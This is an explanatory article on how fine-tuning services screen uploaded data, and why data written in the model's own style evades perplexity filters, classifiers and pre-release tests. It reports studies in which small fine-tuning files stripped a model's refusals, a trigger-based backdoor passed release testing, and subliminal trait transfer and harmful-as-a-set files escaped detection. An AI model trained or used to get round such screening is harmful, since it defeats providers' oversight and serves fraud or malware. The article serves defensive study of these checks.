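# Screening fine-tuning data written in the model's own style

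## What happens between uploading data and getting a fine-tuned model?

Fine-tuning means training a finished AI model further on a small set of new examples so that it takes on a particular task, format or tone. Several AI companies sell this as a service. The customer uploads a file of examples, and the company trains its own model on them and hosts the result. The customer then uses the fine-tuned model over the internet but never receives a copy. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning*, a 2024 Stanford HAI policy brief, named OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered such customisation or had announced it.

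The provider, the company that runs the fine-tuning service, starts with a model it has trained to refuse dangerous requests (the original model). Training on the customer's data then changes it into the fine-tuned model. The same process that teaches a model a firm's house style can also make it help with fraud or accidentally weaken its refusals. Research on this usually starts from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to undo most of the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT.

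Providers run classifiers over the uploaded file, test the fine-tuned model before release, and limit who may upload what. This screening is hardest when the original model, or a close copy of it, wrote the answers in the file. Such own-style data read like the model's normal output, so they contain little that a check for unusual text could flag.

### The file

A fine-tuning job begins with a text file with one training example per line. Each example contains a user's message and the answer the customer wants, and often a system prompt, which is a standing instruction to the model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, as it stood in June 2026, sets the minimum at ten examples and recommends starting with 50, so the whole file can be short enough for a person to read in a few minutes.

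Customers can write the answers themselves or use answers written by a model. OpenAI's guide also recommends distillation, which means collecting good answers from a large model such as GPT-4.1 and training a smaller one, such as GPT-4.1 mini, on them. Microsoft comes closer to own-style data. Its cloud platform can store the questions and answers that pass through a customer's deployed model, and Microsoft lists fine-tuning among the uses for them. A provider can hardly treat model-written answers as suspicious in themselves when its own documentation suggests using them.

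### The upload check

Before training starts, the provider can scan the file. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* (undated, as it appeared in November 2025) describes the procedure for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Software checks the file for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and a category called "hate and fairness". If it finds harmful content above a set severity level, the job fails, and the customer receives a message naming the categories and is not charged. Customers cannot change the thresholds. Microsoft announced these automated evaluations in May 2024, in a post by AliciaFrame (2024).

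In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025), a customer posted the error message the service returned when it rejected a file. The message gave a count of 70 for violence and had a field for the numbers of the offending lines. Line numbers indicate a row-level check, which judges each training example separately. A dataset-level check would judge the examples together and could in principle catch a pattern that no single line shows.

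Ayala's organisation was building a classifier and needed the violent examples to train it. Microsoft had already approved its request to modify the content filters on its deployed models, but that approval did not cover the training check. If the flagged lines did describe violence, the check worked as Microsoft intended. The 70 flags were still false alarms given the purpose of the job, because a content scan cannot determine how the customer intends to use the model.

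Two figures describe how well any such check works. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that it flags. If a file contains 20 harmful examples and the check flags 15, the detection rate is 75%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. If the same file contains 10,000 harmless examples and the check flags 100, the false positive rate is 1%. Even with these rates, only 15 of the 115 flagged examples are harmful. Most customers of a fine-tuning service presumably have no bad intent, so even a low false positive rate means many rejected jobs or a lot of reading for human reviewers.

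OpenAI scans uploaded fine-tuning files, although its guide covers only safety testing after training and doesn't mention the scan. In October 2025 a customer quoted a rejection notice on OpenAI's developer forum, under the title *Fine-tuning blocked*. According to the notice, the file either contained "too many examples" that violate OpenAI's policies or was an attempt to create outputs that do. The phrase "too many" suggests that OpenAI tolerates some flagged examples. The customer reported that OpenAI's public moderation tool had flagged nothing in the file, even at a very strict setting, and that the same file had trained GPT-3.5 without trouble. This is one person's account, and the file may have been rightly rejected. If the account is accurate, the scan differs from the public tool, and customers cannot predict whether a file will pass by running that tool first.

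Microsoft and OpenAI give no detection rates on these pages. In 2023, Qi and colleagues tested several tools on 100 training examples that they had confirmed by hand to be openly harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. Perspective, another moderation service, flagged 4% and 17%, and the open-source classifier Detoxify flagged 6% and 27%. The scan that OpenAI ran on fine-tuning uploads at the time stopped none of the 100. GPT-4, given the usage policy and a scoring guide, flagged all of them, which suggests that the weak results came from the tools of the time rather than the difficulty of the examples. However, a 100% detection rate has to be read alongside a false positive rate, since a check that flags everything also reaches 100%. None of the tools, including GPT-4, flagged anything in a second set of only ten examples, yet training on it raised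 the share of harmful test requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered from 0% to 87.3%.

### Training

The standard method is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability that the model gives the uploaded answers to the uploaded prompts. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Qi and colleagues write the training objective as

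$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of examples, and $s_i$, $u_i$ and $a_i$ are the system prompt, the user's message and the desired answer in example $i$. $\theta$ is the original model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and $\Delta\theta$ is the change training makes to them. The negative logarithm is large when the model assigns an answer a low probability and falls to zero as the probability approaches one. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the sum, called the loss.

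Suppose the original model gives the four tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, and the loss for this answer is 4.16 (using natural logarithms). If training raises each token's probability to 0.8, the product rises to 0.41 and the loss falls to 0.89.

Perplexity is the same quantity, averaged over the $T$ tokens of an answer and turned back from a logarithm into an ordinary number:

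$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p(a_t \mid s, u, a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\right)$$

The perplexity of the four-token answer is 2.8 before training and 1.25 afterwards. Perplexity is in effect the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. It is high for text to which the model assigns low probability, and usually low for text the model wrote itself. This makes it a natural tool for finding strange data but a poor one for finding harmful data in the model's own style.

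The loss contains no term for refusals. Unless the provider adds its own examples, training rewards only matching the customer's answers. If the file contains no harmful requests, nothing in the loss pushes the model to keep refusing them, and the weights that produce refusals can change along with all the others.

### How ordinary data weaken refusals

Qi and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of each model's replies from 1 to 5. The harmful-response rate is the share of replies that scored 5. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples cost less than 20 cents and raised its rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. OpenAI accepts files with as few as ten examples, so a minimum file size does not prevent this by itself.

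They then trained the same model on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers that researchers use to make models more helpful. One pass through Alpaca raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8%, or from about 18 of the 330 requests to about 105. Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. (The starting figures differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt.) Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta, started lower and rose to 16.1% after Alpaca and 12.1% after Dolly. Openly harmful examples do much more damage, but this damage was unintended, and a content scan would find nothing to flag in such a file.

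The damage also depends on the settings of the training run. With Llama-2, larger steps and smaller batches of examples generally made it worse, while extra passes through the data did not necessarily do so. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its earlier safety training, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness, but they do not decide between the two explanations.

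Later studies have repeated the finding on other models and data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) trained Llama 2 and Mistral models on school mathematics problems, film-review sentiment and code, and attacks on both models succeeded more often afterwards. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) repeated the Dolly experiment on Llama 3.1 and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Harmfulness again rose substantially, to average scores between 0.20 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores are not directly comparable with the 2023 percentages because the measure and the learning rate were different. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 25 times the one Qi and colleagues used for Llama-2, although it applied to a small set of added weights and not to the whole model. The models in these two studies have between 7 and 32 billion parameters,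 far fewer than the largest models that providers host.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports, citing several earlier studies, that fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples can compromise a safety-trained model. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field and ran their own tests, which confirmed that purely harmless examples can have this effect. They also found that the success of attacks in general depends heavily on the model, so a figure measured on one model is a weak guide to others.

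*DataShield* (2026) compared models' internal activity on harmful and harmless requests before and after ordinary fine-tuning. The two kinds of request remained clearly separable after fine-tuning, and the internal signal of harmfulness rose somewhat, but so did the tendency to comply. This suggests that the fine-tuned model can still tell that a request is dangerous but answers it anyway, which is a reason to test its behaviour as well as its ability to recognise harm.

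### The test before release

Both companies publish such a test. Microsoft holds a simulated conversation with the fine-tuned model and measures how often the replies contain harmful content, in the same four categories as the upload scan. If the rate in any category is above what Microsoft accepts, the customer cannot deploy the model. According to a separate Microsoft page on data privacy, last revised on 3 October 2025, the company still evaluates fine-tuned models and logs only the verdict, "deployable or not deployable".

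OpenAI's guide has a longer list of 13 categories in which the company assesses the model after each job. They include illicit advice, propaganda, harassment, instructions for self-harm, sexual content involving minors, and sensitive data. Each category has a pass threshold, which the guide does not state. If too many test replies in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which category failed. As of June 2026, OpenAI's companion page, *Safety checks*, extends these checks to all fine-tuned models.

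The choice of categories matters because fine-tuning can weaken refusals more in some areas than in others. When Qi and colleagues trained on ordinary data, refusals were consistently among the weakest in four areas: malware, economic harm, fraud and deception, and political campaigning. None of these is among Microsoft's four categories, though OpenAI's "illicit" category would presumably cover malware and fraud. This compares results on 2023 models with later policies, so it does not prove a gap in today's services, but it does show that a model can lose refusals in areas a published test does not cover.

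A test can also miss behaviour that its questions do not bring out. Qi and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to respond to a trigger, a feature of the prompt that switches on a behaviour learned in training. Its harmful-response rate was 4.2% on the ordinary test requests, close to the original model's 1.8%, but 63.3% when the trigger was present.

### The hosted model in use

A model that passes goes live on the provider's servers under its own identifier, and the customer sends it requests as with any other model. Some screening continues at this stage. Microsoft filters prompts and answers in real time for both original and fine-tuned models. In November 2026 OpenAI described a system that sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk and cuts off organisations that keep exceeding the limits. According to a companion page from June, the system applies to GPT-5 and later models. OpenAI's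 guide lists only models from the older GPT-4.1 family for supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the system covers them. This uncertainty affects a shrinking group of customers, since OpenAI was closing its fine-tuning platform to new users by August 2026, while Microsoft (2026) was still adding to its own service in April.

The customer can upload data and observe the fine-tuned model's outputs, but cannot see the steps in between. Li and colleagues describe an attacker who uses such a service as having the same access. A member of the public who uses the customer's application cannot see the training data either. The provider has the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model. In *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) give these three things to an auditing agent, an AI system that inspects a fine-tuning job and returns a risk score.

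Because the provider has the uploaded data, the original model and the fine-tuned model, it can run checks that no outsider could. It can compute the perplexity of every uploaded answer under the original model, or put the same questions to both models and compare the replies. The published tests, as Microsoft and OpenAI describe them, compare the fine-tuned model's results with a fixed threshold. A model whose harmful-response rate had risen from 0.5% to 4% might pass such a test, while a comparison with the original would show the eightfold rise.

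The provider still does not know what the customer intends, and a failed test does not identify what caused the failure. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) points out that a provider who detects a loss of safety may be unable to tell which examples caused it or how they changed the model, and that the next customer file may cause the problem again.

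## Why does data in the model's own style look normal?

Data in the model's own style look normal because the original model would have written much the same thing if asked. A provider could refuse all model-written answers, but that would block a great deal of legitimate work.

### Legitimate training on model-written answers

Microsoft's Stored Completions feature stores a customer's questions and answers, and OpenAI has offered a feature of the same name as part of a set of distillation tools. *Introducing Evaluation API on Azure OpenAI Service* (GinaLee, 2025) describes Microsoft's version, in which customers can review and filter the saved pairs before pressing "Distill" and picking a model to train. The service then assembles the file. Microsoft requires at least 10 saved answers and recommends hundreds to thousands. Customers cannot open or download the finished file, so Microsoft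 has a record of where the answers came from. OpenAI's route will close soon, as even active customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page.

Distilled answers usually come from a larger model in the same family as the one being trained. Researchers also train a model on its own answers, for good reasons.

One reason data in the model's own style looks normal is that training on it does less damage to the model's other skills. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, trained small open models on programming and mathematics problems. They compared training on the human-written reference solutions with training on solutions each model wrote itself. For the second kind, each model wrote many solutions per problem (32, for example), and the researchers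 kept those that agreed with the reference. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, training on human solutions to a set of short Python exercises lowered scores on other tasks by an average of 34.7%, while training on its own solutions raised them by 3.1%. Scores for the smaller Gemma 2 2B fell by 38.2% with human solutions and 8.1% with its own.

Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to perplexity. Under Llama 3, the human solutions to the Python exercises had an average perplexity of 4.83, compared with 1.69 for human solutions the model had rephrased and 1.16 for solutions it wrote from scratch. To test the explanation, the researchers trained on the human solutions but excluded tokens with a perplexity above 2.5, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the total, from the training loss. The drop in performance on other tasks shrank from 34.7% to 0.2%. The low perplexity that makes own-style data less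 damaging to a model's other abilities also makes the data harder for a provider to detect with a filter for unusual text.

Training a model on its own answers can also improve its performance on the task. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026), Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple had each model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then trained it on those solutions. They removed empty answers and one-line stubs but didn't check whether the solutions were correct. Qwen3-30B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, went from solving 42.4% of the problems in a separate coding test to 55.3%. All six models improved, some by only two or three percentage points.

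Safety researchers also train models on their own output. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that looked for ways to correct ten faults in small open models. One fault was sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's stated belief even when it is false. Of the methods the agents proposed against it, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Across all 1,601 methods, 74% used the model's own output. These shares probably overstate how often researchers would choose this technique, since the agents were not allowed to use answers from a stronger model. Anthropic's summary adds that the agents obtained the non-sycophantic answers by adjusting the model's internal activity while it wrote, so an altered copy of the model produced training data for the original.

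Training a model on data in its own style is increasingly common. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) describes a fast-growing literature in which one model is both teacher and student, writing or scoring the training answers and also learning from them. In *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026), the model restates each human example in its own words, which keeps the content but brings the wording close to what the model would have written anyway. But *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that one form of self-distillation caused more forgetting than an established method of training by reward, and sometimes made the model collapse. Data in the model's own style are therefore not safe by default, even when everyone involved means well.

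### Three cases of harmful own-style data

It may seem odd that a model can learn anything from its own answers. If the file were a plain sample of what the model already writes, it would on average learn nothing. Each answer in the file pushes the weights in the direction that makes that answer more likely. Write $p_\theta(a\mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $a$ to prompt $x$, and $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a\mid x)$ for the push. Averaged over the model's own answers, the pushes cancel:

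$$\sum_a p_\theta(a\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_a p_\theta(a\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

When a model trains on a plain sample of its own answers, the updates from different answers tend to cancel, because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one and making one answer likelier makes the others less likely. In a short file they don't cancel exactly, so some random drift remains. Zhang and colleagues got their improvement because they didn't use a plain sample. They had the model write with settings that cut off its least likely tokens and changed how evenly it chose among the rest. The correctness of the code seems to have mattered much less. In one test they chose settings so loose that about 62% of the answers contained no usable code, and Qwen3-30B-Instruct still rose from 42.4% to 48.1%.

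A model fine-tuned on data in its own style therefore learns mostly from how that data differs from a plain sample of its answers. The customer may have kept only some of the answers, or changed the model or its instructions before generating them. These choices can also introduce harm, which takes three forms that need different checks.

In the simplest case, the file contains openly harmful answers that the original model wrote. Safety training is imperfect, so a model sometimes answers a request that it should refuse. Such an answer has the model's usual fluency and tone, which leaves a filter for unusual text little to detect. A classifier based on meaning can still recognise harmful content, such as instructions for fraud, whoever wrote it. How often it does so depends on the classifier, not on the style of the text.

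Other files contain only ordinary answers and are harmful as a set. No single line is bad, because the harm comes from the proportions or from what the answers have in common. Alpaca and Dolly are unintended examples, since their everyday instructions weakened refusals. Egler and colleagues deliberately built a test collection of this kind for *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025). Each example in their harmful datasets was harmless on its own and passed content moderation, so a content check can work as intended and still approve every line of such a file.

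The hardest case is a file of ordinary-looking answers from an altered copy of the model. Someone has given the copy a trait, by instructions or by training, and its answers may carry that trait even when they are about something unrelated. Anthropic found, for example, that a liking for owls passed from one model to another through lists of numbers. A careful reader of the whole file could in principle name the pattern in answers that are harmful only as a set, but answers from an altered copy may have no pattern that a reader could describe, even though the probabilities behind them differ from the original model's. Removing suspicious examples may not help either. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that, in experiments with Gemini, dropping the suspect prompts had almost no effect on two such traits.

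One file can mix all of these. The distinction still matters when interpreting test results, because a high detection rate on openly harmful answers doesn't show how well a check detects the rest.

### Filters for unusual text

Perplexity filters and outlier detectors look for examples that stand out from the rest, so they work well on strange text. *Winter Soldier* (2025) used artificial training text that nobody had tried to make natural, and a standard quality classifier rated all of it low quality. The text's perplexity was also high, averaging 8.6 and never falling below 6.2, so *Winter Soldier* concluded that a simple perplexity filter could remove it too.

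The same filters can do worse than chance on fluent text. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) reports an average perplexity of 7.8 for slanted model-written answers and 14.1 for ordinary ones, so a filter that removed the highest scores would have removed mostly harmless text. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a filter of this type found 2.80% of the harmful examples in one task at a false positive rate of 5%, while flagging 5% of examples at random would find about 5% of the harmful ones. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), most configurations of outlier detectors found none of the harmful examples, and the best one missed more than half.

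These figures come from different kinds of text and different scoring models, so they cannot be compared directly. A perplexity of 8.6 was suspiciously high in one study, while ordinary answers averaged 14.1 in another. A provider would have to set a separate cutoff for each kind of data customers upload, including poetry, computer code and insurance forms.

Measurements by Wu and colleagues suggest that flagging text the model finds too predictable, in order to catch harmful text that scores low, would identify data in the model's own style but not whether training on it would do harm. The solutions that Llama 3 wrote for the Python exercises had an average perplexity of 1.16, with very little spread, so a filter that flagged everything below 1.5 would catch nearly all of them. Yet those solutions were correct, harmless, and better for the model than the human ones.

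A reversed filter might still be useful for sorting files. A provider could send predictable files to a more thorough check and give the rest only the basic one. This wouldn't help if most files were predictable, and many may be, because customers and researchers now widely train on model output.

### What one example can reveal

Perplexity is only one possible score, and a better one might exist. Statistics puts a limit on what any score can achieve.

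Suppose that harmless answers come from a source $Q$ and harmful ones from a source $P$, each of which assigns a probability to every possible answer. A row-level check amounts to a set $E$ of answers that it flags. Its detection rate is $P(E)$, the probability that a harmful answer falls in the set, and its false positive rate is $Q(E)$. The total variation distance between the sources is the largest gap that any set can produce:

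$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_E\,|P(E)-Q(E)|$$

It follows at once that

$$\text{detection rate}-\text{false positive rate}\le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

The distance runs from 0, when the sources are identical, to 1, when they never produce the same answer. If it is 0.1 and the provider accepts a false positive rate of 1%, no check on single examples can detect more than 11% of the harmful ones. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) use this bound in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* to study how well anyone can tell machine-written text from human text. The bound holds for any two sources, including two copies of the same model.

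The bound is not an obstacle for openly harmful answers, because a reader can tell most of them from harmless ones, so the distance is large. The bound matters in the other two cases, where individual answers from the two sources look alike.

As a harmless example, suppose the original model, asked to review a restaurant that serves fish and meat, recommends the fish half the time. Someone wants a model that prefers fish and uploads reviews that recommend it 60% of the time. Every review is polite, plausible and well written. The best check on a single review is to flag it if it recommends the fish. This check has a detection rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 50%, and the difference of 0.1 is exactly the total variation distance between the two distributions of reviews. The check is useless in practice because it would flag half of all honest reviews.

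### What many examples can reveal

A check of the whole dataset can detect the slant by counting recommendations. In 1,000 honest reviews, the provider expects 500 recommendations of fish, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000\times0.5\times0.5}\approx15.8$. The slanted file contains about 600, which is 6.3 standard deviations too many. Only about one in seven billion honest files would have a count that high by chance.

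The KL divergence measures how fast such evidence builds up:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

The logarithm compares how probable an answer is under the two sources, and the sum averages this comparison over answers drawn from $P$. The probabilities of independent examples multiply, so their logarithms add, and the average for $n$ examples is exactly $n$ times the average for one. The reviews give $0.6\log1.2+0.4\log0.8\approx0.020$ each (using natural logarithms), or about 20 for a thousand. The total variation distance between whole files also grows, but it can never exceed 1.

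| Reviews in the file | KL divergence | Total variation distance | Expected excess of fish, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.999 | 6.3 |

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that, in general, if the two sources differ at all, the distance between samples of $n$ independent examples approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows. They also show that the number of examples needed for a given quality of detection grows with $1/\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the distance between single examples. If the slanted reviews favoured fish 55% of the time instead of 60%, the provider would need about four times as many reviews.

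A check that judges 1,000 reviews one at a time still belongs in the first row of the table unless somebody adds up its results. Adding up the results doesn't help if the check measures perplexity. The original model gives fish and meat a probability of one half each, so the perplexity at the word that names the dish is 2 for either dish. The average at that word is therefore 2 in both an honest file and a slanted one, even with a million reviews. If the original model had given fish a higher probability than meat, the slanted file would have a slightly lower perplexity than an honest one and would look even more normal.

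### What counting requires

The calculation assumed that the provider knew to count fish. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the best possible detector compares the probability of the data under both sources, here the original model and the altered copy. A provider can compute only the first probability, because it does not have the altered copy that may have written the file. It also has no description of the pattern that somebody may have put there.

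A provider can test many patterns instead of one. It can count dishes, adjectives, sentence lengths, languages and combinations of these. About 1,400 words already form close to a million pairs. But a provider that runs a million tests will see some large deviations by chance. If it accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm on an honest file, it can raise the alarm at 2.3 standard deviations when it tests a single feature, but it needs about 5.6 to keep the same overall 1% across a million features.

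Searching through a million features takes only about six times as much data as testing the right one. A file needs about 136 reviews before its expected excess reaches the single test's threshold of 2.3 standard deviations, and about 790 to reach the search's threshold of 5.6. With 1,000 reviews, the provider would still detect the slant in about three cases out of four. The search fails if the pattern is not among the listed features, which is likely when the answers come from an altered copy whose trait no reader can see in the text.

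A slant is harder to detect in a small file. OpenAI suggests starting with 50 examples, and 50 slanted reviews would recommend fish about 30 times, where 25 would be normal. Even a provider that knew to count fish recommendations could flag only files with 34 or more if it allowed a 1% false positive rate, and it would detect the slant about 16% of the time. A file may also contain fewer independent examples than lines, because customers often produce many lines from one template.

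The most serious difficulty is that honest files are skewed too. Suppose a fish restaurant uploads 1,000 genuine reviews, and 900 of them recommend the fish. That is 25 standard deviations from an even split, four times as far as the slanted file. Customers pay for fine-tuning because they want a model that differs from the original. Nearly every honest file will therefore fail a test of whether it matches the original model's usual output, and larger files will fail more clearly.

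A fairer test would compare each file with those of similar customers. Suppose the true share of fish recommendations averages 50% across honest restaurants, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A file with 60% is then about one standard deviation above the average. More reviews would measure the 60% more precisely without making it any more unusual, so the advantage of a large file disappears. A content classifier avoids this problem because it compares each answer with a written policy and doesn't need to know what is typical of restaurants, but this helps only where the harm is visible in a single answer.

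## How well do classifiers on uploaded examples work?

A row-level classifier scores each training example separately against a list of prohibited categories, such as violence or fraud. The provider sets a threshold, and the classifier flags every row whose score reaches it. A separate rule sets how many flagged rows stop the fine-tuning job. OpenAI's rejection notice refers to "too many examples" but gives no number.

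### From a score to a verdict

Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *CAREBench*, published a complete scoring procedure for chatbot replies to prompts that involve risks to children. A provider could score uploaded answers in the same way. Three large models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) read each prompt and reply and rate the harm from 1 to 5. Their instructions include four similar cases that people have already labelled, two acceptable and two unacceptable. A weighted average then combines the ratings:

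$$s = 0.05\,s_{\text{Gemini}} + 0.25\,s_{\text{GPT}} + 0.70\,s_{\text{Opus}}$$

A reply is unacceptable if $s$ is 1.7 or more. Ratings of 3, 2 and 1 give 1.35, so the reply passes. If Opus rates it 2 instead of 1, the average rises to 2.05 and the reply fails.

The researchers chose the weights and threshold that agreed best with human labels. The panel matched those labels in 79.6% of cases, slightly more often than two parents agreed with each other (78.0%). The same three models matched 73.9% when they had no labelled cases to consult and a reply failed only if most of them rated it 3 or higher. The 79.6% is probably slightly too high, since the researchers tuned the panel on the same labels they used to grade it. A more basic problem is that the parents disagreed on about a fifth of the cases, so no threshold could satisfy both.

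Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate. The right threshold for a provider depends on what happens to a file after the classifier flags it.

### Small classifiers and large judges

A provider can screen examples with a small classifier trained only to label text as safe or unsafe. It can instead give a large general model, usually called a judge, a written policy and ask whether each example complies. The judge is easier to update because the provider only has to edit the instructions, while a small classifier usually needs new labelled examples and more training.

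Small classifiers are much faster than models that write out their reasoning first. *RealGuard* (2026) lists 29 milliseconds per check for Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter classifier from Meta, and 792 milliseconds for a reasoning model of the same size. Checking 5,000 rows one at a time would take about two and a half minutes with Llama Guard 3 and 66 minutes with the reasoning model. The longer delay is a nuisance in live chat, which most of these tools are built for. It matters much less before a training job, when a provider can also check many rows at once.

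Cost isn't a major obstacle either. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reports that a million checks cost $13.54 with a 2-billion-parameter classifier and $0.17 with a much simpler statistical one. Even at the higher price, checking 5,000 rows costs about seven cents. Those classifiers screened for attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, so their prices apply to uploads better than their accuracy does.

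Larger models aren't reliably better at this task. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a 0.3-billion-parameter classifier that came within 1.7 points of the best average score for recognising harmful prompts. *Exstill* (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter classifier with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open OpenAI model that applies a written policy. On French prompts, the small classifier had an F1 score of 87.9 and the OpenAI model 82.4. F1 combines missed cases and false flags into one figure, with 100 as perfect. In both comparisons, the developers were testing their own product.

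*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten trained classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 new ones. All ten were less accurate on the new prompts, by 6.3 to 57.2 points. The largest drop was for Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the highest overall accuracy of the ten. Customers upload text that no benchmark contains, so a provider should measure a classifier on its own customers' files before trusting a published score.

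Large judges also miss some harmful content. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) objects that nobody can verify that a judge identifies harm correctly, that judges are expensive, and that they act only after a model has produced the harmful text. The timing objection matters little here because an upload check still comes before training.

A provider can also combine the two by running the small classifier on every row and the judge only on the rows the classifier flags. If the classifier flags 10% of a 5,000-row file, the judge reads 500 rows, which takes under seven minutes at 792 milliseconds each. The judge can clear false flags, but it never reads harmful rows that the classifier passed, so the classifier's threshold for flagging should be low.

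### How many flagged rows should stop a job?

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless row in a thousand, a false positive rate $f$ of 0.1%. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a harmless file of $n$ rows is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If a classifier has a 0.1% false positive rate per row and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a harmless file of 5,000 rows is $1-0.999^{5000}$, or 99.3%. A provider that rejected every flagged file would turn away almost every honest customer with a file of that size. Tolerating a few flags per file is far easier than improving the classifier enough to bring the risk down to 1%, which would require a false positive rate of about two in a million.

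| Rows in a harmless file | Expected false flags | Chance of at least one | Lowest limit that rejects under 1% of such files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 4.9% | 2 flags |
| 500 | 0.5 | 39.4% | 4 flags |
| 5,000 | 5 | 99.3% | 12 flags |
| 50,000 | 50 | nearly 100% | 68 flags |

The limit on the percentage of flagged rows has to depend on how many rows the file has. Twelve flags are 0.24% of 5,000 rows, while two flags are 4% of 50, so a single percentage for all files would be too strict for small ones or too loose for large ones.

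Tolerating any flagged rows also lets some harmful ones through. Suppose the classifier detects 80% of harmful rows and the provider rejects a 5,000-row file once 12 rows are flagged. A file with five harmful rows has about a 15% chance of rejection. With ten, the chance is about 71%, and with 20, rejection is nearly certain. Fine-tuning on a file of only ten openly harmful examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Ten such examples would presumably have less effect among 5,000 ordinary rows, but the provider would still train on them almost three times out of ten.

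A false positive rate of 0.1% may also be optimistic. The two classifiers in *Exstill* flagged 9.8% and 20.0% of PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful. Most customers' rows are surely easier to classify, but a customer who works on a sensitive subject might upload thousands of rows like these. At 9.8%, a file of 5,000 such rows would produce about 490 false flags. Chance alone would typically move that number by about 21 in either direction, enough to hide a few dozen harmful rows.

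In practice the errors aren't independent, because rows from one customer resemble each other. Imagine that the classifier wrongly flags one row in ten in files from 1% of customers, and none in files from the other 99%. The average false positive rate is still 0.1%, but a 5,000-row file from the first group would get about 500 false flags, far above any sensible limit. The same few customers would be rejected every time, probably those who study hate speech, moderate forums or classify political posts.

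Removing the flagged rows and training on the rest would be less drastic than rejecting the file. Losing five rows out of 5,000 makes little difference, but the customer with 500 false flags could lose exactly the examples the model was supposed to learn from.

### When the original model wrote openly harmful answers

A classifier that judges meaning can catch openly harmful answers written in the model's own style. But it might be more lenient on text from its own model family, and a provider would naturally use one of its own models as the classifier.

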